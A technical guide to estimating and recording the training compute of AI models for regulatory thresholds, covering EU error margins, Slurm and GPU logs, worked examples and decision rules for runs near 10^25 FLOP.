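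The labels are sometimes less precise than the evidence. Epoch AI rates a figure as "Confident" even when the developer published it directly, so the same threefold interval applies to a measured total and to an estimate that assumes a utilization. Each label also reflects whichever is least certain of compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a poor label because its dataset size is unknown.

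### The Commission's 30% and the Forum's 5%

The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgment, accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It allows this because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

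The margin applies to the total, so a 50% error in a small stage is acceptable if the total stays within 30%. The 30% is a share of the reported figure, so a provider can report up to 43% more than the true figure (1 ÷ 0.7) but only 23% less (1 ÷ 1.3). A report of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would thus be within the margin for a model that really took 1.28 × 10^25. But a provider whose own best estimate was 1.28 × 10^25 couldn't report the lower figure, because it must report what it honestly believes. Its written assumptions are the main evidence of what it believed.

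The margin is best read as covering errors in measuring the compute that the Commission counts. A provider can't use it to leave out a category, such as private synthetic data, because that category is less than 30% of the total.

The Frontier Model Forum allows deliberate simplifications of the count, such as ignoring embeddings, normalization or the small network that routes tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model, if together they change the total by less than 5%. This limit doesn't cover uncertainty about hours, utilization or missing logs, so an estimate can meet it and still be wrong by a factor of two.

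In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed a similar rule, under which approximations would be presumed valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission's final guidelines replaced this with the 30% margin, which limits the error of the estimate as a whole. The draft had no such limit, so the change is not simply a sixfold loosening. Providers can decide how to divide the 30% between simplifications and poor data.

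The 6ND estimate can fail the stricter test. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is up to 7% lower than a count that includes attention. With a gap that large, the Forum would expect a more detailed calculation, while the Commission would accept 6ND.

A developer can usually estimate pre-training compute to within 30%. Counting operations from its own logs should bring the error below 10%. An estimate from chip-hours can also work, but only if it uses measured utilization and excludes unproductive hours. Including those hours was enough to put the estimate for Reflection's Beam model outside the 30% margin.

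Post-training compute is harder to estimate, because some parts may be uncertain by a large factor. If the true compute of one part could be three times the estimate, that part alone can push the error past the 30% margin once it exceeds 15% of the total. If it could be ten times the estimate, the threshold falls to about 3%. A provider that bought a lot of synthetic data may therefore need a more accurate figure from the seller. Outsiders can rarely get within 30% unless the developer has published the architecture, the token count and an account of its post-training.

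### Averaging the estimates or explaining the gap

In their annex on measurement, the experts advise developers to make both estimates and report the harmonic mean, which they consider more robust than a single estimate. For two estimates, a and b, it is 2ab ÷ (a + b). Suppose the architecture gives 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware gives 1.4 × 10^25:

| Average | Result | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
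| Harmonic mean | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Geometric mean | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

The harmonic mean is the lowest of the three means unless the estimates are equal. Using it would be inconsistent with the experts' advice on mixed number formats, where they prefer to overstate compute.

One reason to lean toward the lower figure is that hardware-based estimates are often too high, because people include unproductive hours or assume too much utilization. The harmonic mean limits the effect of a high outlier, but it is more sensitive to a low outlier than the other averages are. If a faulty script had missed most of the tokens and given 10^24 FLOP, the harmonic mean with 1.4 × 10^25 would be 1.9 × 10^24, less than a seventh of the hardware-based figure.

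When the two estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, the choice of average barely matters, because the harmonic mean is only 3% below the arithmetic mean. The choice matters when the gap is large, but a large gap usually means that one estimate contains a mistake or that the two cover different work, and then neither calculation supports the average.

Explaining the gap is more work but gives a better answer. Two different sets of facts could lie behind the example:

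- The hardware-based estimate used all the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization. The logs show that 23% of the hours were unproductive, which lowers it to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chips' own counters show 30% utilization, which lowers it to 8.1 × 10^24. Attention adds 6% to the architecture-based estimate and raises it to 8.0 × 10^24. The model is below the threshold.
- The architecture-based estimate left out 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for generating text in reinforcement learning, so the right figure is 1.2 × 10^25. The chip-hours included evaluations, which the Commission excludes, and removing them lowers the hardware-based estimate by 14%, also to 1.2 × 10^25. The model is above the threshold.

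The harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24 in both cases, which is 22% too high in the first and 19% too low in the second. Both errors would be within the Commission's margin, but in the second case the provider would wrongly conclude that it had no duty to notify.

The 30% margin also limits how large an unexplained gap can be. Two estimates can both lie within 30% of one reported figure only if the larger is no more than about 1.86 times the smaller (1.3 ÷ 0.7). The estimates in the example differ by a factor of 1.87, so no single figure, including an average, is close enough to both. The provider has to find the cause of the gap, or at least evidence that one estimate is wrong, before it can justify a single number.

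It can then report the better-supported figure with its error and mention the other estimate as a check. In the first case, the statement might be "8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, ± 10%, from the operation count including attention; chip-hours and measured utilization give 8.1 × 10^24". Readers can test each part of this statement, which they couldn't do if it gave only an average of the two estimates.

### Which method each body prefers

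Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which makes sense because it works mostly from published papers, and these give parameter and token counts more often than a measured utilization. It still recommends the utilization-based method as a check.

The Frontier Model Forum considers both methods valid but calls the architecture-based one more precise and often preferable. It suggests using chip time first, as a quick way to decide which models need a careful count. Its chip-time formula multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilization, so it gives only an upper bound. For Llama 3.1 405B, that bound is above California's threshold and nearly three times the 6ND estimate.

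The experts favor the hardware-based method for regulation. They argue that it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design. A regulator could also roughly check the estimate against information from the chip supplier. For verification, the experts want providers to report both estimates.

The Commission has no general preference between the two methods and lets providers choose, "as appropriate to what is being estimated", but its counting rules favor the architecture-based method. Chip-hours don't separate one technique's operations from another's, so the experts advised against excluding particular techniques from the total. The Commission excluded several. To measure the remaining compute from chip-hours, a provider would have to run the excluded work on separate chips, which the experts expect to slow communication during training,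 or estimate that work another way and subtract it.

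## Recording a run from job logs and training logs

Both estimates use data from three kinds of log. A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records how many chips each job held and for how long. Monitoring software records how busy the chips were, and the training program records steps, tokens and checkpoints. Most of the work is matching these logs to each other, because one training run can consist of hundreds of jobs.

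### What the scheduler records

Many clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler from SchedMD. Slurm's sacct command lists past jobs. SchedMD's manual for the command, *sacct*, defines over a hundred fields, but a compute record needs only a few.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| AllocTRES | The resources the job held, including GPUs |
| ElapsedRaw | Running time in seconds |
| State | How the job ended, such as COMPLETED, FAILED, NODE_FAIL, PREEMPTED or CANCELLED |
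| Restarts | How many times Slurm put the job back in the queue and restarted it |
| SLUID | An identifier for one attempt at a job, which changes at every restart |
| NodeList, Start, End | Which servers the job used, and when |

A job's accelerator-hours are the number of GPUs in AllocTRES times ElapsedRaw, divided by 3,600. Queue time doesn't count, since a waiting job has no GPUs allocated.

Slurm's default settings can make the total badly wrong. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, Slurm doesn't record GPUs until an administrator adds them to the AccountingStorageTRES setting. For jobs that ran before then, the GPU count is the number of servers times the GPUs in each, provided the job had whole servers to itself.

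Once the setting is on, one GPU can appear twice. In SchedMD's *Ticket 12031*, a support request, the entry for a job with a single RTX 3090 lists the chip by its model name and again under the generic name. A script that adds up every GPU entry would count two GPUs. Slurm also writes a separate row for each step within a job, and these rows list the job's GPUs again. The --allocations option leaves out the step rows.

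Restarts can cause a much larger error. When Slurm requeues a job after a failure, the new attempt keeps the old job number, and sacct shows only the latest attempt unless the user adds the --duplicates option. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, describes a 1,024-GPU job that Slurm requeued 35 times. By default, sacct would show only one of its 36 attempts. The Restarts field gives the number of missing attempts. The SLUID is the best way to tell attempts apart, because Slurm starts reusing job numbers after it reaches a maximum.

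Kubernetes, the other common system for running jobs on a cluster, has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. It runs programs in units called pods. A pod's entry contains the GPUs it requested, its start time, its exit code and the number of restarts. It keeps details of only the most recent exit that led to a restart. The entry disappears when a person or an automatic cleanup deletes the pod, so the operator has to copy the information into a separate database before then.

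*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center with one Slurm cluster and one Kubernetes cluster. For both clusters, the team kept a job database that recorded each job's submission, start and end times, final status and requested resources. The team stored chip readings separately, taking one every 15 seconds.

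### What the chips record

The usual monitoring tool on Nvidia hardware is Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Its most important reading for compute is tensor-core activity (PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE). By default, DCGM reports an average for each second.

The log should also include clock speed, because activity alone can overstate the work done. In a sample test from Nvidia's *Profiling*, an A100 showed 93% activity, which would mean 290 TFLOP/s at full clock speed, but the chip performed only about 253.

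The median "GPU utilization" reading was 97% on one of Acme's clusters and 99% on the other, but the chips' processing units were active only about 40% of the time. That 40% includes time when a processing unit had work but was waiting for memory.

Before engineers use one of Nvidia's detailed profilers, they have to pause DCGM's profiling on the whole server, and DCGM returns blanks during the pause. A script that treats the blanks as zeros will understate utilization. On some systems, the tensor-core reading is missing altogether because nobody switched it on. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes how to enable it on the company's Run:ai platform. A team should check that the reading is enabled before a run, because it can't recover the missing data afterward.

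DCGM takes readings for each chip, so someone has to match them to jobs using each job's server list and start and end times. The list can change at every restart. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 chips, where operators repeatedly excluded faulty servers from training. Its chip readings cover 55 days and its job logs cover 73, so a team using only the readings would have no data for 18 days.

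### What the training program records

A useful training log has a line for every step, or every few steps, with the time, step number, batch size, sequence length and total tokens so far, plus a line for each saved checkpoint. The number of tokens in a step is the batch size, counted in sequences, times the sequence length. The training program should log the values it used, because the settings file may show only the values planned at the start.

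The running total of tokens can be lower than the number the chips processed, because training programs normally save the total in each checkpoint and load it again after a restart. If a job crashes at 110 billion tokens and the next one starts from a checkpoint at 100 billion, the total drops back to 100 billion. At the end of the run, the total counts the tokens that shaped the final model but not the 10 billion the first job processed after that checkpoint.

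The position in the dataset can instead overstate how much data the model has trained on. When the error suddenly rose during training at Acme, the software went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches that followed.

### Matching jobs to runs

Kokolis and colleagues use the term "job run" for all the scheduler jobs that belong to the same training task. On Meta's clusters, no job could last more than seven days, and a more important job could take its chips after two hours. A 54-day run would have needed at least eight jobs even if nothing had failed.

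Smaller runs are also split into multiple jobs. The 504-chip cluster had 224 multi-server training sessions in 73 days, about three a day. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs, each followed by a relaunch from the latest checkpoint. For the models in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption, although Slurm can also start the next job in a chain automatically. Either way, each new job gets its own number, and the scheduler's standard fields don't show that it continues the previous one.

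A single job may also try several learning rates in turn, or generate data for three different models. If a researcher launches each experiment as a separate step within the job, Slurm records each one in its own row with its own running time. If experiments share chips at the same time, the hours have to be split another way, such as in proportion to the operations each performed. A job that generates data for several models should have its own run identifier, which each model's record can then cite.

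Acme's researchers had to sort jobs into types afterward, using the job names and the division that ran each job, and some jobs remained unclassified. Putting three tags on every job avoids most of this guesswork.

| Tag | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project | small-chat | The same for all work that might count toward one model, including data generation |
| Run | run-7 | Stays the same through restarts and changes in the number of chips; a new experiment gets a new one |
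| Parent checkpoint | run-7/102/24000 | The checkpoint the job loaded, by run, job and step; "none" if it started from scratch |

The checkpoint's name has to include the job. After a rollback, two jobs may each save a checkpoint at step 30,000, and only one of those checkpoints leads to the final model.

A fourth tag for the type of work, such as pretraining, data generation or evaluation, is useful because counting rules treat these differently. Slurm can hold the tags in its Comment, Extra or WCKey fields, but it saves Comment and Extra only if the administrator has turned on saving for them. Staff can edit those two fields later, so the program that launches jobs should also write the tags to the training log. On Kubernetes, the tags can be pod labels. The launcher can also reject any job that lacks the tags.

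### Four jobs worked through

In this invented example, a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on H100s. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 4.19 million tokens, and each token takes 4.5 × 10^10 FLOP, including attention. The program saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

| Job | GPUs | Hours | State | First step | Last step | Steps run | Steps kept | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
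| 101 | 256 | 10.2 | COMPLETED | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 2,611 |
| 102 | 256 | 4.5 | NODE_FAIL | 18,000 | 25,200 | 7,200 | 6,000 | 1,152 |
| 103 | 128 | 8.2 | CANCELLED | 24,000 | 31,200 | 7,200 | 4,000 | 1,050 |
| 104 | 256 | 10.2 | COMPLETED | 28,000 | 46,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 2,611 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **50,400** | **46,000** | **7,424** |

Job 102 crashed when a server failed, and job 103 continued from the last checkpoint, at step 24,000, with half as many chips. The error then began to climb, so the team cancelled job 103 and went back to the checkpoint at step 28,000.

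The number of steps kept from each job is the next job's first step minus that job's first step. For job 102, that is 24,000 − 18,000 = 6,000. A script can calculate this by starting at the final checkpoint and following the parent tags back to the beginning. If the batch size changes during a run, the script should subtract token totals instead of step numbers.

The run processed 211.4 billion tokens in 50,400 steps, using 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The 46,000 steps that led to the final model account for 192.9 billion of those tokens and 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The other 4,400 steps were lost and used 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

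The lost steps did not contribute to the final parameters, so the European Commission's total excludes them, though Casper and colleagues would count them. The team should report 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP in the EU and record the lost compute on a separate line. It will need that figure if someone later merges the abandoned checkpoint from step 30,000 into the final model.

The GPU-hours need the same correction. The kept steps took 6,542 GPU-hours, 88% of the total, at two seconds a step on 256 chips or four seconds a step on 128. Lost steps took 626 GPU-hours. The other 256 GPU-hours went to starting up and, in job 102, to waiting for Slurm to detect the failed server. Model FLOP utilization during training was 37%. Applying it to all 7,424 GPU-hours would give 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 13% too high.

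A careless query would also undercount the hours. If Slurm had restarted job 102 under the same job number, a default listing would have omitted the failed attempt and its 1,152 GPU-hours. A query for only completed jobs would have omitted jobs 102 and 103, which together contributed 10,000 of the final model's training steps.

### What happens on real clusters

Selecting only completed jobs is a bigger mistake on a real cluster. About 40% of jobs at Acme failed, and completed jobs used only 20–30% of GPU resources. Long pretraining jobs often fail or are cancelled, but training then continues from their checkpoints. On the larger of Meta's two clusters, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed, and 10% were interrupted to free chips for higher-priority jobs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time.

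A small share of jobs uses most of the compute. Kokolis and colleagues analyzed 4 million jobs run on two clusters over 11 months, totaling more than 150 million A100-hours. More than 90% of the jobs used fewer than eight GPUs, and together they took less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs took 66% of GPU time on one cluster and 52% on the other. On Acme's Kubernetes cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. A team that can check only a few hundred job records by hand can still cover most of the compute by starting with the largest jobs.

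*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) relays that 419 of them were unexpected and that hardware caused 78% of these.

Published figures for the share of time that went into useful training differ partly because the teams measured different things.

| Training | Chips | Useful share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% | Useful training time over elapsed time |
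| Largest runs on Meta's research cluster | 2,048–4,096 | About 90% | Queueing counts as lost time; restart and saving times assumed |
| ByteDance, over three months | 9,600 | 97% | Effective training time, as relayed by *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Beam | 6,144 | 77% | Training steps that contributed to the final model, over all chip-hours |

Only Beam's figure can be used directly with chip-hours in the hardware formula. Kokolis and colleagues include queueing time in the total, so multiplying chip-hours by their 90% would subtract queueing hours that the scheduler's count already excludes. They also could not reliably measure lost steps or restart times across their clusters, and assumed five minutes for each restart and each checkpoint.

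Their formula is still useful for forecasts. If queueing is short, it comes to

useful share ≈ (1 − failures per day × (restart time + checkpoint interval ÷ 2)) ÷ (1 + saving time ÷ checkpoint interval)

with all times in days. The top line covers restarts and repeated steps, since a crash loses half a checkpoint interval on average. The bottom line covers time spent saving. A job on 2,048 of Meta's GPUs would fail about 1.7 times a day. With five minutes per restart and per save, the best interval between checkpoints is about 93 minutes, and the useful share is 89%. Repeated steps and saving each take about 5% of the time. Newer software saves checkpoints in the background, which reduces both losses because teams can then save more often.

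### Why the experts would accept aggregated logs

*Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that with 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs about every 30 minutes. The experts conclude that submitting a log for every GPU would be unwieldy, and that regulators should consider accepting the average number of GPUs taking part, average utilization and total running time instead.

Their failure rate of one every 30 minutes is plausible. Llama 3's interruption rate, scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, gives the same figure. At that scale, the rates on Meta's two research clusters would mean one failure every 18 minutes on one and every 49 minutes on the other.

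The amount of raw data also supports them. One reading per second from 16,384 chips over 54 days makes 76 billion values for a single metric. Detailed traces are larger still. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Tencent that has run for over six months on more than 10,000 GPUs and reduces the trace for each training process from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per step. With 10,000 processes and a million steps, this reduces the total from 100 petabytes to 27 terabytes.

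Averages over a whole run can give the wrong total. Suppose a run spends half its time on 256 chips at 40% utilization and half on 128 chips at 20%. The averages are 192 chips and 30%, and multiplying them gives a total 10% too low, because utilization was higher when there were more chips. Recording one row per job, with its chips, hours and average utilization, avoids this error. Even if a failure forced a new job every 30 minutes, a 100-day run would produce only about 4,800 rows, which fit in a spreadsheet. A regulator could accept that table, and the developer could keep the more detailed readings in case of questions.

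### A template for the run record

The run record brings the figure and its evidence together in one file. This one covers the four jobs above.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Inputs | 192.9 billion tokens kept; 4.5 × 10^10 FLOP per token; 7,424 H100-hours, of which 6,542 useful; no parent checkpoint |
| Sources | Slurm rows for jobs 101–104, with SLUIDs; training logs; model settings and code version |
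| Method | Operation count, with chip-hours as a check |
| Assumptions | All sequences at full length; BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s |
| Exclusions | 4,400 lost steps (8.3 × 10^20 FLOP); evaluations |
| Error | ± 5%, mostly from attention |
| Person responsible | The engineer who made the estimate and the colleague who checked it |
| Date | When they made the estimate, and which version of the rule they used |
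| Later corrections | Old figure, new figure, reason, name and date |

The file should contain copies of the job rows and the relevant log lines, because cluster operators often delete old accounting data. A correction should be a new entry that leaves the old figure visible. Otherwise, nobody can later tell what the developer knew when it decided whether to notify a regulator.

In their annex, the experts ask providers to keep five things: the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, utilization as measured and as predicted from smaller experiments, the estimation method with its assumptions, the training time, and the architecture with its parameter counts. Elsewhere they recommend a formula for each phase, with links to supporting documents. The template covers most of this, but the record of a large run should also include the predicted utilization and a separate set of inputs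 for each phase.

The annex's list doesn't include exclusions or an error estimate, so a developer could comply with it and still leave a reader unsure what the total covers. The itemized report that Casper and colleagues propose would fill part of that gap, because it must include a justification for every estimate and exemption. They don't specify the technical inputs, though they suggest that regulators publish templates and acceptable error margins. Neither source requires a named person, a date or a history of corrections, all of which an auditor would need to follow up on a figure several years later.

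### Which experiments a script can record

For most experiments, a script can store an upper limit on compute with the job's tags, so nobody needs to count operations or fill in the template by hand. An eight-GPU H100 server running for seven days, the longest Meta allows a job to run, can perform at most 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP in BF16 or 9.6 × 10^21 in FP8. Both are less than a tenth of the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP.

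The script should add up the limits for all the jobs in a run, since a long series of small jobs can become a large run. Even the four jobs above could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in BF16, so automatic recording would be enough for them too. The type-of-work tag also lets the script set evaluation jobs aside.

A person should review a job if its tags are missing, if its parent checkpoint took a lot of compute to train, or if its output will help train another model. For data generation jobs, the script can leave the entry open and prompt the researcher afterward to record whether the team used any of the output.

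## Choosing the level of review when the estimate is near a threshold

A run estimated at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would still be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 if the true figure were three times as high. If the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, the true figure could be above or below the threshold, and the developer has to decide how to treat the run before anyone can know which. An unnecessary review and a missed one rarely have equally bad consequences, so the better choice can differ from the one implied by the best estimate.

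### From a cheap estimate to a final correction

A developer with hundreds of planned runs can follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to start with a rough estimate and refine it only where necessary. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Before a run starts, a script makes a cheap estimate from the planned settings and gives it an error range.
2. If the range includes a threshold, an engineer makes a careful estimate, with a separate error for each stage.
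3. The developer assigns the run to a review tier, using a decision rule it chose beforehand.
4. During training, the script adds the compute used so far to the compute still planned. If the total or the plan changes, the developer repeats step 3.
5. At the end, the engineer replaces the forecast with the measured total and corrects the tier if necessary.

The last step also improves later forecasts. If a team's last ten runs used, on average, 8% more compute than planned, the team should add 8% to its next forecast. It can use the scatter around that average to decide how wide the error range should be.

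The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing models for dangerous capabilities, describes a similar filter. A developer may set a minimum number of FLOP below which it does not run these tests on a model, unless the model has specialized abilities. If the training plan could still change, the developer tests the model.

### Estimates that leave the side undetermined

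With the European Commission's 30% error margin, a reported figure is safely below 10^25 FLOP only if it is under 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3), and safely above only if it is over 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 ÷ 0.7). A smaller error margin would narrow the range between these two figures.

| Error | Reported figures that could be on either side of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.11 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 |
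| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |

Better measurement can often take an estimate out of the band around the threshold. A provider with an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP can do this by reducing its error from 30% to 10%. With an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would need to reduce the error to 1%, which is unrealistic for a forecast that includes post-training.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to compare the best estimate with the threshold, without allowing for error in the estimate. A more cautious rule is to compare an upper bound instead, such as the figure the true total has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Under a third rule, the developer calculates the probability that the run will cross the threshold and applies the stricter review if that probability is above a set cut-off.

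These are really one rule with different cut-offs. If errors in both directions are equally likely, going by the best estimate means applying the stricter review when the chance of crossing is above 50%. Using the upper bound just described means applying it above 5%. The stricter review is worthwhile when the chance of crossing times the cost of a missed review is greater than the chance of staying below times the cost of a needless one. This gives

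cut-off = cost of a needless review ÷ (cost of a needless review + cost of a missed one)

If a missed review costs nine times as much as a needless one, the cut-off is 10%.

A developer can defensibly use its best estimate to choose the level of review when too much review and too little would do about equal harm, or when either mistake is easy to correct. An example is a company deciding whether a small experiment needs a short form. The estimate has to be free of known bias, though. Plain 6ND leaves out the compute used for attention, so a developer that relied on it would miss more reviews than it expected.

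Using the estimate's upper bound to choose the tier makes sense when a missed review could do lasting harm and an extra one takes little work. It also gives teams a reason to measure compute carefully, because a vague estimate is more likely to put their run in the stricter tier. But if estimates can be off by a factor of three and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, every run estimated above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would go in the stricter tier, including many that are far below the threshold.

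Setting the cut-off by weighing the two possible mistakes suits large runs, where someone can take the time to do it. This works poorly for new training methods, because the probability may be little more than a guess. The developer should fix the cut-off before it sees the estimate, or a team in a hurry may choose one that gives the answer it wants.

### What each mistake costs

In the EU, a provider that fails to notify the European Commission risks a large fine, and the Commission can also require it to reduce the model's risks or recall the model. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even if the Commission classifies it much later, so a provider that discovers its mistake late will already have missed some of them.

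A late review may also fail to prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some models could be dangerous before release, for example if they behave unexpectedly during testing or if attackers steal the weights during training.

A needless review mostly wastes staff time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and testing a model for specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The paperwork adds little. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies already have details like the expected compute and training dates, and that documenting them costs a small fraction of what a frontier run does.

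Needless notifications also take up the regulator's time. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Training Compute Thresholds* projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and its projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. If the number is near the top of that range, the unit would have little time for each model even without extra notifications.

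For a single run near 10^25 FLOP, a missed notification probably does the provider many times more harm than a needless one. This favors notifying even when the estimated chance of crossing the threshold is well below 50%. For thousands of small experiments, needless reviews add up and a missed one rarely matters, so it is reasonable to choose the level of review from the best estimate.

### What the EU text leaves open

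The Commission's guidelines are unclear about an estimate just under 10^25 FLOP. They refer to whether "the estimated value" meets the threshold, which suggests using the best estimate. But they state that a provider may have to notify early if it can foresee that the threshold is "reasonably likely to be met". They don't give a percentage for this, so a 44% chance could qualify.

*Training Compute Thresholds* has a similar gap. It recommends that regulators define "reasonable certainty" about crossing the threshold but doesn't propose a definition.

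The 30% margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The two-week deadline can also start when the model actually crosses the threshold. The guidelines don't explain what happens if a provider makes an honest estimate within the margin and learns only later that the model had crossed the threshold.

A provider in this position can't easily notify just to be safe, because it would have to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold, and an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 doesn't show that. It could instead send the AI Office the estimate with its error range and ask how to proceed. If it decides not to notify, it should record the reasons and the date.

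### A plan that comes to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a provider plans to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Attention adds 6% to the 6ND figure, post-training adds 10%, and private synthetic data adds 15%. Amounts in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The errors are assumed standard deviations, so the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of being within one standard deviation of the estimate.

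| Part | Calculation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, parameters | 6 × 70 billion × 18 trillion | 7.56 | |
| Pre-training, attention | 6% of 7.56 | 0.45 | |
| Pre-training, total | | 8.01 | 0.40 (5%) |
| Post-training | 10% of 7.56 | 0.76 | 0.38 (50%) |
| Synthetic data | 15% of 7.56 | 1.13 | 0.34 (30%) |
| **Total** | | **9.90** | **0.65 (6.5%)** |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model's training compute has a 44% chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Training on 220 billion more tokens than planned, an increase of 1.2%, would bring the best estimate to the threshold.

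During training, the team decides to extend pre-training by 10%, to 19.8 trillion tokens, and leaves the other stages unchanged. The total rises to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Original plan | Extended plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 9.9 × 10^24: lower tier | 1.07 × 10^25: upper tier |
| Upper bound, with a 5% chance of exceeding it | 1.10 × 10^25: upper tier | 1.18 × 10^25: upper tier |
| Upper tier if the chance of crossing is over 10% | 44%: upper tier | 85%: upper tier |

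After the extension, all three rules give the same result, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding to extend. With the synthetic data already made, the total would be 9.95 × 10^24 at the end of pre-training and would cross the 10^25 threshold early in post-training. A provider that waited for the running total to reach the threshold could miss the deadline by weeks.

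The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025 would have made the first check easier to pass. It called for an estimate of only pre-training compute before the run, because providers might not yet know how much compute they would use afterward. The original plan's first estimate would then have been 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines call for an estimate of the cumulative total from the beginning.

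### What the running total adds

Now suppose pre-training ends as planned, without an extension. The provider has measured the compute used for pre-training to within 2% and for synthetic data to within 10%, but the chance of crossing the threshold is still 41%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from post-training, which hasn't started.

The provider can reduce this uncertainty by limiting how much post-training it does. The estimate is now about 0.85 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. If the provider caps post-training at 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP and can measure that stage to within 10%, the total would be at most about 9.65 × 10^24, with a 4% chance of crossing the threshold. All three rules would then put the model in the lower tier. The cap would also have to cover updates after release, because the EU counts compute over the model's whole life.

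### When the developer can know the figure

*Training Compute Thresholds* sets out what a developer typically knows at each stage of planning.

| Stage | Time before pre-training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months | Approximate parameter count and the most compute it could use |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months | Rough parameter count and amount of data |
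| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks | Settings tested on smaller models |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks | Final settings and reserved chips |

The experts recommend giving the first notification when the developer commits its resources, but they are inconsistent about when that happens. The table puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, while their summary gives both one to three weeks and three to four weeks. The difference affects whether the regulator is notified before training starts. A provider that knows four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts, whereas one that knows three days ahead can wait until 11 days into training.

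The Commission requires an estimate before the run but doesn't specify how far ahead. A developer should make its careful estimate during the scaling experiments, while it can still change the plan, and update the estimate when it reserves the chips. Belfield points out that advance notice of the dates also helps outside evaluators have staff ready when training ends.

The experts propose two further reports, one after training and one when the model is final. The Commission didn't adopt these stages, but they are useful times for a developer to make its own corrections.

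### Runs without a fixed length

Some teams train until the model stops improving, or keep updating it indefinitely. They have no planned total to compare with the threshold, but they can calculate when they would reach it:

days left = (threshold − compute so far) ÷ compute per day

Suppose a training run has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and continues on 4,000 H100s at 40% utilization, which adds 1.37 × 10^23 FLOP per day. It will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If the compute used so far and the daily rate are both 10% higher than estimated, it will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

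For continuous training, the experts suggest triggering notification when the provider commits to a training schedule that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. They also recommend stating the shortest and longest planned durations. If the team in the example plans to train for another 20 to 40 days, the total will be between 8.7 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Approving the full 40 days makes the crossing foreseeable, even if the team hopes to stop earlier. If the team has approved only 20 days, it can repeat the calculation before each renewal.

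### Experiments on an existing checkpoint

When an experiment starts from a checkpoint, its total compute includes the compute inherited from that checkpoint. If the total might reach a higher tier than the one in which the developer reviewed the checkpoint, the developer can use the total to choose the experiment's tier. Otherwise, it can use only the new compute.

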